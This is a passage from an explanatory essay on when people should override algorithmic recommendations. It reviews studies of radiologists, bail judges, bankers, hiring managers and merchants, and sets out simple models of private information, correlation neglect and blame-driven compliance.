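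The corrected score is only a prediction, so a worker who agrees with it may still be wrong. The investigations provide some separate evidence. In the same 11–15 band, more than half of the investigated cases with understated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases.

The workers had heard the call and could look up the correct values in the county's records, while the faulty tool lacked both sources. What the caller said was private information in the ordinary sense, but the correct values were private only until the county fixed the fault. The study is therefore good evidence that people with their own access to the facts can catch corrupted inputs, but weaker evidence that they know more than a working system. The workers had also learnt to make these decisions before the tool was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether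 people trained with it would do as well.

### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of private information more directly, by controlling what information radiologists and an AI each had. The experiment, first published in 2023, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients. They saw some X-rays alone, some with the AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had. This information can matter a great deal to a diagnosis. For example, a cloudy patch on the lung is probably pus from pneumonia if the patient has had a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if she hasn't.

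Seeing the patient's history brought radiologists' estimates 4.0% closer to the verdict of five specialists. This modest gain may slightly overstate the improvement in accuracy, because the specialists had read the history too, and a misleading note could have pulled both groups in the same direction. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their estimates on average, mainly because the radiologists combined the predictions badly with their own views.

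Angelova and colleagues summarised the 2023 version of the study by Agarwal and colleagues as finding that AI predictions helped only when radiologists also had the context. In the August 2026 version, the effect of combining AI predictions with context is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a 2024 reanalysis by Yu and others, in which radiologists' characteristics and past performance did not predict whom the AI would help.

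Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, used blood tests as the outcome to avoid judging radiologists by the opinions of other radiologists. They calculated how well an ideal reasoner could predict the test results from an image model's output, alone and then with the radiologist's written report. The reports added information to all five models tested, and each model added information to the reports. But the calculation cannot show whether the reports helped because radiologists knew more about the patients or because they read the images better.

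### What stays private when models read the file

The AI in the radiology experiment lacked the patients' histories because someone must go through such notes by hand to protect patients' privacy before an AI can be trained on them. As organisations overcome obstacles like this, systems will see more of the relevant information and less of it will be known only to people. This has hardly happened in the courts, where tools still rely on a few inputs such as age, criminal history and pending charges, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Language models that read the whole file take in much more, and *ComplLLM* (2026) describes a way to train one to find information in text that existing decisions have failed to use.

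When the model has the whole document, people mostly contribute a better reading of it. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which a language model rated about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference on ten aspects, such as novelty and soundness. When human ratings replaced the model's on a few selected aspects, using 20–30% of the human input, the combined ratings predicted the papers' final scores about as well as a full set of human ratings. The reviewers had the same manuscript as the model, so their advantage was mostly not private information. The final scores also came from human reviewers, which favours human ratings as predictors.

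This shrinkage makes discretion riskier. In the lender's week of 1,000 applications, the system got 100 cases wrong, and the clerks had decisive facts in 40 of them. If a new model reads the clerks' notes and gets 30 of those 40 right, only 10 useful overrides remain. About 11 random overrides elsewhere would cancel their benefit, compared with about 46 before. The clerks may not realise that the model now reads their notes. A clerk who overrides because of a phone call that the model has already taken into account makes the same mistake as the manager who cuts the bread order twice, so the screen should at least list what the model has read.

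Some facts will be missing from the file no matter how well a model reads it. A fact may be too recent, such as a road closure an hour ago. Others come up only when someone asks, as when a doctor learns that a patient takes a blood thinner that no record mentions. A system that only reads records cannot discover these, although one that questions patients might. People may also tell a clerk or a nurse things they would not say on a recorded line, so an office that records every conversation to give its model more information may find that applicants explain less.

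## How people combine a recommendation with what they know

A manager can have information that a forecasting system lacks and still use it badly. Premise 4, that people can tell when their private information matters, may therefore be false even where premise 3 is true.

Suppose a system forecasts that a shop will sell 100 units of a product next week. The manager knows about a promotion that will sell another 40, but the system has no data on it. She expects ordinary sales of 90, which is a little low, and adds the 40 to get 130. If the system is right about ordinary sales, the correct forecast is 140. She partly trusts both the system's forecast and her own, so she orders the average, 115. The next product has no promotion. The system correctly forecasts 100 and she forecasts 90, so she averages them again and orders 95.

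This habit is called naive advice weighting: averaging one's own estimate with the algorithm's at a fixed weight, whether or not one has private information. If her forecast is h, the algorithm's is m, and w is the weight she gives herself, her final forecast is

wh + (1 − w)m.

Her own forecast has two parts, h = r + v, where r is her reading of the recorded facts and v is the effect of what only she knows. Substituting this gives

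m + w(r − m) + wv.

The correct forecast is m + v. She has used only 20 of the 40 units of her private information, and has also included 5 of the 10 units by which she misread the ordinary sales.

No fixed weighting of the two forecasts solves this. If one product in ten has a promotion like this one, her average error is 7 units when she always splits the difference and 10 when she always uses her own forecast. It is 4 when she always accepts the system's forecast, which is 40 units too low on promoted products and exactly right on the rest. If she adds 40 for a promotion and otherwise leaves the system's number alone, she makes no errors.

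Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, tested how people combine an algorithm's predictions with information the algorithm doesn't have. In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see the algorithm's predictions. They tended to give those predictions the same weight each time, so they followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't. This increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. Telling such people to trust the algorithm more, or less, would reduce one of these mistakes and make the other worse.

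In a second experiment, showing participants which features the algorithm used reduced the error by 25%, even when the algorithm was otherwise a black box. A list of features reveals much less than an explanation of how the algorithm reached its forecast, but a manager can use it to check whether the forecast already allows for promotions.

In a third experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues steered participants away from averaging and asked them to depart from the algorithm only because of private information. This reduced the error by 34%. These are large gains from simple changes, but an online task with a fixed set of products may be easier than the job of a manager, who also has to recognize when something she hears at work is private information.

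The same idea works when software does the combining. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes that organisations ask people how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it doesn't use, instead of asking them for a forecast of their own. It proves, in simplified models, that this question leads to more accurate predictions because human judgement contains random error. For example, a manager might typically misjudge ordinary sales by 15 units and the promotion's effect by 5. If the two errors are unrelated, her whole forecast is typically off by about 16 units, while her answer to the narrower question is off by only 5.

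A method called FIND corrects managers' ordinary forecasts after they make them. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, a survey of 39 papers in *Management Science*, Flicker (2025) found in eight experiments that the method did better than both the managers' own orders and purely algorithmic ones.

### Counting the same evidence twice

To adjust only for private information, people need to know which parts of their opinion rest on it. Suppose a clerk sees two missed payments in an applicant's credit extract and thinks he is a poor risk. She becomes more confident when she sees that the system recommends "decline". But the system's score may be poor because of the same two missed payments, in which case she has learnt very little. Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for the mistake of treating two opinions as independent when they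 rest partly on the same evidence.

Neglecting the overlap between one's own evidence and the AI's can cause large errors. In the disease example from *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, one person in 1,000 is sick, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two raise it to 83.1% if they rest on separate evidence. If the AI instead reads the same scan as the doctor and always flags the same patients, its flag adds no information and the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who neglects the overlap will still believe it is 83%, and may treat a patient who is very likely healthy.

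Amin and colleagues, who built this framework, prove that the benefit of assistance is a difference between two quantities:

benefit = what the AI adds to the person's information − the cost of combining the two badly.

Whether a person benefits from an AI's predictions depends on two quantities. The first is how much the predictions would help an ideal reasoner who already knew everything the person knows. The second, when error is measured as squared error, is the average squared gap between the person's estimate and the ideal reasoner's. When the second is larger than the first, the person would do better without the AI, even if its predictions are informative.

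Suppose every fact about an applicant is equally informative. The clerk knows ten facts, and her general experience of applicants is as informative as two more. The system uses five facts, four of which she already knows. An ideal reasoner would add only the new fact, which would reduce her mean squared error by about 8%. A clerk who treats the system's estimate as independent of her own counts four facts twice, and her error rises by about 4%. Suppose she does the same with a better system that uses ten facts, eight of which she knows. The proportion she knows is unchanged, but the system now adds two new facts, and her error falls by about 6%. An ideal reasoner's would fall by 14%.

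More generally, let N be the number of facts the system uses, K the number she knows, M the worth of her general experience in facts, and λ the share of the system's facts that she already has. Under the model's assumptions, a clerk who neglects the overlap benefits from the system only if

N > (2λ − 1)(K + M).

If she has half or fewer of the system's facts, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so the system always helps her. If she has more than half, the system improves her decisions only if it is strong enough, and a weak one makes them worse. Amin and colleagues find that at very high overlap, the best arrangement switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone as the AI improves. They also find that if people never get better at using the AI, the AI alone eventually becomes the best arrangement at any degree of overlap.

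The people in this model know exactly how accurate they and the AI are, and their only mistake is to neglect the overlap between their information and the AI's. Real people make other mistakes too. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists neglected the correlation between their own information and the AI's predictions but also gave the AI too little weight, according to the original abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). The two errors can partly cancel, because someone who gives the AI less weight also double-counts less. Training that only taught radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore increase the damage from double counting.

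Another remedy is to show people less of the algorithm's output. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to judge simplified versions of real applications, and paid them 10 cents for each correct decision. Some worked without AI, some saw a score from an AI, and others saw only whether the score was above a threshold. Those who saw whether it was above 50% were 4 percentage points more accurate and about 7% faster than those who saw the score itself, and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. The choice of threshold matters, since people shown the 50% threshold also did better than those shown a threshold of 30% or 70%.

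Showing people less information can help because it hides differences that they misuse. Suppose an AI gives an applicant a 55% score for repayment. A loan officer who gives the AI too little weight may decline him even though the score favours approval. If the screen shows only "above 50%", she can't distinguish him from an applicant who scores 90%, and she is more likely to approve him.

However, the specialists in this experiment had no private information, because their own judgements did not help to predict repayment once the AI's score was known. Anything that made them follow the AI more closely was therefore likely to help. A clerk who has just taken an applicant's phone call does have private information. She needs to know whether he scored 49% or 5%, since a good explanation might outweigh the first score but not the second.

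The experiment also provides some direct evidence against premise 4. Dreyfuss and Hoong found that specialists who thought they had less insight than the AI responded more to its advice. The others responded less because they believed they had an advantage over the AI, which none of them had in this setting. Their confidence had some basis, since they were more accurate than their colleagues when working without AI, but it was a poor guide to whether they could improve on the AI.

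### Following a recommendation without believing it

A clerk might combine all the evidence correctly and still follow a recommendation she thinks is wrong, because if she approved a loan against the system's advice and the borrower defaulted, she would have to explain the default.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a recommendation as a default. The person in their model wants what the organisation wants, but she suffers an extra loss when she departs from the recommendation and is wrong. This loss could come from an audit or public criticism. It could also be psychological, because people tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and they may use the recommendation as the reference point for measuring losses.

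Let G be the profit on a good loan, L the loss on a bad one, and D the clerk's extra penalty for a bad loan that she approved against advice. The lender wants her to approve if the probability of default is below G / (G + L). When the system recommends "decline", she will approve only if the probability is below

G / (G + L + D).

With the earlier figures of $1,000 and $5,000, the lender's limit is still one sixth, or about 17%. If the penalty feels to her like another $4,000, her own limit is 10%. If she correctly puts an applicant's risk at 14%, she declines the loan, even though it would earn the lender $160 on average. The lender loses that expected profit and never finds out that she had information the system lacked.

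The model also includes the opposite penalty, for rejecting a recommendation to take a risk that would have turned out well. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) notes that in lending, bail and mental health care, a mistake is visible only if the decision-maker was lenient. This penalty is probably small in those fields, so the fear of blame mostly makes people harsher.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest two changes to the system. If people are afraid to depart from "decline", the system should stop recommending it for some borderline applicants. It could also give no recommendation when it is least certain. The clerk can then infer that the case is close, and she is free to use her private information without a penalty. She loses the information a recommendation would have given her, but in a close case this is usually not much.

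### Bail in Kentucky

Albright's study of bail decisions used a change in Kentucky law as a natural experiment. A court officer in Kentucky phones a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, and the judge sets bail in a few minutes. In spring 2011, officers used a twelve-question checklist to classify the risk of rearrest or a missed court date as low, moderate or high, and they could tell the judge the result. The questions included whether the defendant had another case pending. In June, a new state law recommended release without money bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk. The checklist stayed the same. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

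This law changed judges' decisions even though they already had the predictions, which suggests that recommendations do more than convey a prediction. Relative to high-risk cases, for which the law recommended nothing, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk cases, from a base of 31%. The rise appeared at every risk score below the cut-off. Just below the cut-off, it was about 6 points, from a base of 16%.

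The law also required officers to discuss the risk level with the judge, which had been optional, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time. Albright measured this at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides and any difference in decisions must come from the risk level. The results imply that judges had used the risk level in about 80% of cases before the law. After allowing for the other 20%, lenient decisions still rose by 30–40% for cases near the cut-off. Albright also checked people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges very probably knew already that these people were low risk, but release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

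Albright attributes the effect to liability, because a judge who releases someone on the legislature's recommendation can share the blame with the legislature if that person commits a crime. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself and consists mostly of anecdotes, such as New York judges saying in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. Kentucky's judges may also have followed it because they thought it right to respect a recommendation from elected lawmakers. A lender's clerk has less reason to defer to a vendor's software in that way, so the effect on her could be smaller. Even in Kentucky, judges set money bail in about half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

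*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* offers better evidence that blame affects whether people follow recommendations. Judges who faced re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to their usual behavior shortly afterwards. An election changes the consequences of a mistake for the judge but gives her no new information about a defendant. The increase in compliance also made little difference to how many defendants missed court or were rearrested.

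Garcia and colleagues (2025; also summarised in the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*) studied hotel managers who could accept an algorithm's recommended price or take the easier option of leaving the old price in place. The managers changed prices too seldom, even though the recommendations were exaggerated to prompt them to act. They had valuable private information, but their inertia cost the hotels more than that information was worth, and letting the algorithm set prices would have substantially improved results.

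### Why people may never learn how good the system is

A clerk's own decisions determine which outcomes she sees, which can limit how many of these mistakes experience corrects. Even after a few hundred cases, she may not know how often the system is right or how often she is right to disagree with it.

In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) model a person, such as a doctor, who supervises a machine that repeatedly makes high-stakes recommendations, such as whether to perform a biopsy. Because the stakes are high, the doctor does what seems best for each patient and doesn't experiment to find out how good the machine is. She learns whether the machine was right if she orders the biopsy, but usually not otherwise.

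Suppose a doctor thinks a machine that recommends biopsies is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right 60% of the time). Each biopsy that confirms the machine's recommendation multiplies the odds that it is good by 1.5 (0.9/0.6). Each one that contradicts the recommendation divides the odds by 4 (0.4/0.1), so it takes more than three successes to make up for one failure. If she decides against a biopsy, the odds don't change. As her trust falls, she orders fewer of the biopsies that only the machine recommends, which are the ones that could restore it.

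De Véricourt and Gurkan show that such a person may hesitate forever, regularly overruling the machine but never completely ignoring it. She may also come to believe that the machine is better than she is when it isn't. Both failures can occur without any prejudice against machines, so a high override rate doesn't prove that employees are prejudiced. *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), an account of the research by the researchers' business school, ESMT Berlin, reports Gurkan's view that people need to learn from the machine constantly rather than selectively. For a doctor, this could mean an unnecessary biopsy, but a lender could approve a few small loans to see whether they are repaid.

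Without such checks, a clerk's experience can make her too confident. Suppose that over a year she approves 30 applicants whom the system would decline, and 27 of them repay. She also declines 30 whom the system would approve, and 27 of those would have repaid too. She sees outcomes only for the first group, so she believes that 90% of her overrides are right, when only 50% are. If a good loan earns the lender $1,000 and a bad one loses it $5,000, her refusals cost the lender the same $12,000 that her approvals earned.

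## Whether overrides make decisions better

A clerk cannot tell how good her overrides are if she never learns whether the applicants she declined would have repaid. Researchers who study her records face the same problem, which they call selective labels, because they see outcomes only for cases that people decided one way. A court's records, for example, show missed hearings and new arrests only for the defendants it released before trial.

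Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases and releases 800 defendants, of whom 120 (15%) then miss court or get arrested again. Researchers call either outcome pretrial misconduct. The algorithm would also have released 800 defendants, but not all the same ones.

| Who would release | Defendants | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Both the judge and the algorithm | 700 | 91 |
| Only the judge | 100 | 29 |
| Only the algorithm | 100 | unknown |
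| Neither | 100 | unknown |

The judge's releases led to 91 + 29 = 120 cases of misconduct. The algorithm's releases would have led to 91 plus an unknown number among the 100 people whom only the algorithm would have released. Her overrides helped if that number is above 29 and did harm if it is below 29. Data on the released defendants can't show which is true, because the judge detained those 100 people and nobody saw what they would have done if released.

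A judge may have detained a defendant because of something the risk score leaves out, such as a threat against a witness. Assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same scores would erase the private information that the researcher wants to test. Without that assumption, researchers can conclude very little from the records. When Angelova and colleagues tried the best and worst assumptions about detained defendants in their bail study, they found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

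### Two ways around the missing outcomes

Many courts assign cases roughly at random, so judges see similar defendants but differ in leniency. A judge who released everybody the algorithm would release would show how that whole group behaves. Such a judge rarely exists, but researchers can extrapolate from those who come close. If the misconduct rate in the group is 12% for judges who release 80% of it and 13% for judges who release 90%, a straight line through those points reaches 14% at full release. In the example, that would be 112 cases of misconduct among the algorithm's 800, compared with the judge's 120, so her overrides did slight harm.

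The method is least reliable at the end of the line. If nearly every judge detains the same few defendants, and those few are much more dangerous than the rest, the line underestimates the true rate.

Another approach is to show the judge the recommendation in a randomly chosen set of cases. Suppose she decides 1,000 cases without it and releases 680 people, of whom 150 are arrested again and 530 are not. In another 1,000 cases she sees it and releases 700, of whom 145 are arrested again and 555 are not. She made 5 fewer harmful releases when she saw the recommendation. Because the cases were assigned at random, both groups contain about the same number of people who would not be arrested again if released. She released 25 more of these people when she saw the recommendation, so she detained about 25 fewer. In total she made about 30 fewer errors, although the number of errors in each group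 is unknown.

The randomized trial tests whether a recommendation helps someone who is free to override it. To test whether the freedom to override improves on the recommendation, researchers compare judges with the algorithm. A recommendation could help a judge a great deal even if her overrides lost half of the benefit she would have gotten by always following it.

### Bail judges and their overrides

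Angelova and colleagues applied the first method to 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risks of missing court and of a new arrest. It recommended detention for defendants with the top score for new-arrest risk, about 16% of cases. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

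Angelova and colleagues estimate that, with each judge's release rate held fixed, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points (15%) compared with the algorithm's, or about 300 extra offences a year. The algorithm did better than 90% of the judges and worse than the other 10%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than a lottery that released the same share of defendants at random, though this figure is much less certain than the 90% (standard error of 14 points, compared with 6).

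The averages show how judges could do worse than a lottery at choosing whom to release. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. If the judges had released everyone, the estimated rate would have been 14.7%. For every 1,000 defendants, that means about 132 cases of misconduct among the 830 released, compared with 147 if all 1,000 had been released. The 170 detained defendants would have added only 15 cases, a rate of about 9%, so they were apparently safer than the people the judges released. This 9% is rough, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would change it by about six points.

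The main result depends less on the exact line. Even when Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made the assumption most favourable to the judges about the remaining cases, at least 87% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Luck alone does not explain the differences between judges, because a judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise.

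### Bad predictions or other goals

A judge may look like a poor predictor because she has a goal other than preventing misconduct. Judges in this city can legally consider only the risk of misconduct when they decide on release, and officials tell them so explicitly. But judges don't necessarily obey, and even those who do may care more about violent crime than about missed hearings.

Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison separately for missed hearings, new arrests and violent arrests, and got similar results. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

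It is unlikely that the less accurate judges were accepting extra misconduct in order to treat racial groups more equally, because the more accurate judges tended to be the fairer ones. About a third of all the judges did have a smaller gap than the algorithm between the release rates of white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to offend.

Some judges may be more lenient towards certain people, such as the young. A judge like this would do badly overall but could still do well within each age group, because there she would be choosing by risk. Angelova and colleagues split the cases by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

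This check works only for groups recorded in the data. A judge who releases a man because he has a sick child at home would still look like a bad predictor. Her decision counts as a mistake under this city's law anyway, but it might be a legitimate choice at sentencing, where Angelova and colleagues accept that their method is hard to apply.

### What the better judges did differently

To find out what set the better judges apart, Angelova and colleagues separated the judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm from the rest of the 62. The rest, the better group, included somewhat more than the top tenth of judges. On average, the better group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the other group's was 3.5 points above.

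The better judges did not override the algorithm less often than the other judges. The two groups also did not differ noticeably in experience, politics or legal training, although former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. Both groups used the recorded information in much the same way.

The better and worse judges seem to differ in what they added to the recorded information. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only that information, then estimated how well the imitations would have done. Both imitations did about equally well, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges did better than their imitation and the worse judges did worse than theirs, so whatever else they took into account helped the first group and hurt the second. This is what one would expect if premise 4, that people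 can tell when their private information matters, is true of a few judges and false of most.

The report that judges received on each defendant contained some of this extra information, which the algorithm did not use. The worse judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicts misconduct particularly well. They were more likely than the better judges to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which do predict misconduct.

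The worse judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed.

Better prediction may not fully explain the better judges' results. At the same risk score, they were 9 percentage points more likely to attach drug or alcohol conditions to release and 13 points more likely to require supervision, while the worse judges were 10 points more likely to set money bail. If treatment or supervision prevents some misconduct, the better judges would have had better results even if they had released the same people as the worse judges. Part of their advantage would then come from choosing helpful conditions, which an algorithm that recommends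 only release or detention cannot do.

### A trial that withheld the recommendation

Simple comparisons of courts before and after they adopt a risk tool have produced conflicting results. *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, lists several for the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used score based on age and criminal history. In two places, release without bail rose by 20 and 11 percentage points, with no matching change in missed hearings or new arrests. In a third, missed hearings fell from 30% to 24% and new arrests from 20% to 15%. The courts adopted the PSA as part of larger reforms, so these changes may have had other causes.

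*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to demand cash bail or release the person on a signature, with no deposit. The trial randomised whether the judge received the PSA's scores and recommendation. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial, so its results are not conclusive.

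The judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when shown it. But the judge's error rate did not change significantly, and neither did the share of needless cash bail or of releases that ended in a new arrest. Ben-Michael and colleagues also analyzed cases where the PSA recommended cash bail separately from those where it recommended release, and found no clear sign that the judge was overriding the right recommendations.

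The same judge decided cases with and without the PSA, and might have applied something learnt from it in one case to later cases. This would make the two groups of decisions more alike and could hide a benefit. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests partly to reduce this risk.

They also estimated what would have happened if the PSA had decided alone. This is harder, because when the judge demanded bail from someone the PSA would have released, nobody knows how that person would have behaved if released on a signature. The estimates are therefore ranges, but they still show that the PSA alone would have imposed substantially more needless bail than the judge. The judge was clearly better if a needless demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new arrest. Below that ratio, the data could not show which was better.

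This result can be consistent with the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, in which most judges would have done better to follow the algorithm. That study kept each judge's own release rate and let the algorithm choose only whom to release, whereas the Dane County comparison used the PSA's recommendations as they stood, including its cut-off for cash bail. A tool can rank people by risk better than a judge and still make more errors because its cut-off is too strict.

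Suppose the PSA recommends cash bail for 100 people who each have a 40% chance of a new arrest. If both kinds of error are equally bad, following the recommendations produces 60 errors and releasing everyone produces 40. A judge who overrides all 100 recommendations improves the decisions by using a better cut-off, even with no extra information about the people.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions. This result is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026, especially if they can read the whole case file.

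### Bankers who knew no more than the AI

Neither bail study separates the value of private information from the value of a second opinion. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), an experiment at a large German savings bank, comes closer because its bankers had no private information about the borrowers. The researchers trained an AI on about a million past personal loans to predict default from seven facts, such as the borrower's income and the interest rate. They then asked 27 experienced bankers to recommend whether customers should invest in such loans. Each banker assessed ten loans using the same seven facts, first alone and then with the AI's risk rating, and made the final recommendation. The loans had already ended, so the researchers knew whether each borrower had defaulted.

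The bankers' final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30% of cases. Their accuracy was 3 percentage points lower than the AI's. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few bankers, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about eight points to a gain of about two, so it doesn't show that their involvement was harmless.

The bankers' departures from the AI were better than random. When there are only two options, each departure either corrects an error or creates one. To lose 3 points by changing 30 recommendations in 100, the bankers must have been right in about 13 or 14 of them, or 45%. The AI was wrong about 30% of the time on the loans that customers later saw, so changes made at random would have been right only about 30% of the time. The bankers had some idea of where the AI was wrong, but not enough to improve on it. (They saw its risk rating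 and not its recommendation, so some of the differences may come from a different view of how much risk is acceptable.)

The bankers' involvement also made customers more likely to follow the advice. Yang and colleagues gave 130 customers advice on ten loans and told them that it came from an AI, from a banker working with an AI, or from a banker. On the four loans where the AI and the bankers gave identical advice, customers followed it 79% of the time when told that a banker had worked with the AI and 68% of the time when told that it came from the AI alone. They followed it about as often when told that it came from a banker alone, so they probably did not expect the combination to be more accurate. A follow-up online experiment suggested that they found a human adviser emotionally reassuring.

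Customers who received the joint advice also earned more, by 45% in the statistical model. The model uses the logarithm of each payoff, which gives great weight to investments that lost nearly everything, so the average gain in euros may well have been smaller. Following advice more closely helps only if the advice is good, so if the AI had been unreliable, the banker's reassuring presence would have led more customers into bad investments.

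### Hiring managers and merchants

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied a job test that 15 firms introduced at different times across 131 locations. The test rated applicants for low-skilled service jobs green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whom they liked. The study counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired.

Workers stayed about 15% longer after firms introduced the hiring test. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who made more exceptions to its recommendations hired workwho left sooner. If managers had made exceptions because they knew something useful about the applicants, those workers should have stayed longer. The comparison uses only the people each manager hired, so it doesn't require guessing how rejected applicants would have performed. But the firms did not assign exceptions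 at random, and managers who made many of them may also have run less pleasant workplaces, which would make workers leave sooner regardless of how well they were chosen.

Kesavan and Kushwaha avoided this problem in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), which reports an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's tool made decisions from past data, and merchants could override them. Overall, their overrides reduced profitability by nearly 6%. The losses came from mature or declining products, while overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing. Growing products have short sales histories, which may not reflect current demand, so merchants who talk to suppliers and garages are most likely to have information the tool lacks about these products.

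### Why the results differ

Results from laboratory experiments are similarly mixed. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

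Studies therefore disagree partly because they compare different things. A hospital's data can show both that its doctors decide better with an AI's advice and that the AI would have done better without the doctors. Even the gain from adding advice has been small in the courts, where Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

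Whether overrides improve decisions also depends on how much private information people have and how easily they can recognise it. The savings bank's bankers had none about the borrowers. The bail judges had a little, since they generally decided from the report before the hearing, and the hearing usually lasted less than five minutes. The merchants probably had a good deal about growing products and much less about parts that had sold steadily for years. Most experiments that show people and AI the same facts will miss any benefit private information brings in a real office.

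Bad overrides do more harm when the tool is more accurate. With two options, overriding a randomly chosen recommendation adds 0.8 errors on average if the tool is wrong 10% of the time, and 0.2 if it is wrong 40% of the time. An employee whose overrides improve on a poor tool could therefore, with the same judgment, make a good tool's results worse. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the city's simple scoring system with a machine-learning model, the estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%.

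An average over many people and cases can also hide overrides that improve decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Rambachan of bail decisions, in which at least 20% of judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide the cases where judges made these errors improved decisions. Whether it should have decided all the cases depended on how bad one thinks it is to detain someone who would have caused no trouble.

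## Who should be allowed to override, and in which cases

Some overrides help and others do harm, so an organisation can allow some and not others. It can let people decide only the cases where the system's confidence is low, or give recommendations only where people are unsure. It can also block the overrides that look worst, limit how many each employee may make, or allow overrides only by employees with a good record. These rules differ mainly in how much they depend on premise 4, that people can tell when their private information matters.

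### Uncertain cases for people, confident cases for the system

The simplest division sends a case to a person when the system's prediction is close to a coin toss, and automates the rest. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, work out where the boundary should be. (Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the radiology experiment.)

Let x be an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement is true. Suppose the estimates are calibrated, which means that 70% of the statements rated at 70% really are true. An organisation that always follows the AI is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let A(x) be the probability that a person who sees the estimate x judges the statement correctly. People should then decide the cases where

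A(x) ≥ max(x, 1 − x),

and the organisation should automate the others.

Economists would call A(x) a sufficient statistic, because it contains everything about people's behaviour that matters for choosing the rule. The designer needs to know only the net effect on people's accuracy, not whether they are overconfident, are lazy, or know things the AI doesn't. The designer can measure the whole curve in one experiment and use it to predict the accuracy of rules that nobody has tried.

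The shortcut works only if people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. They would have to be as accurate when shown 70% for a mix of cases at 50% and 90% as when every case shown as 70% is at 70%. This condition tends to fail when the person's evidence overlaps with the AI's, as it often does in an office where both have the same file.

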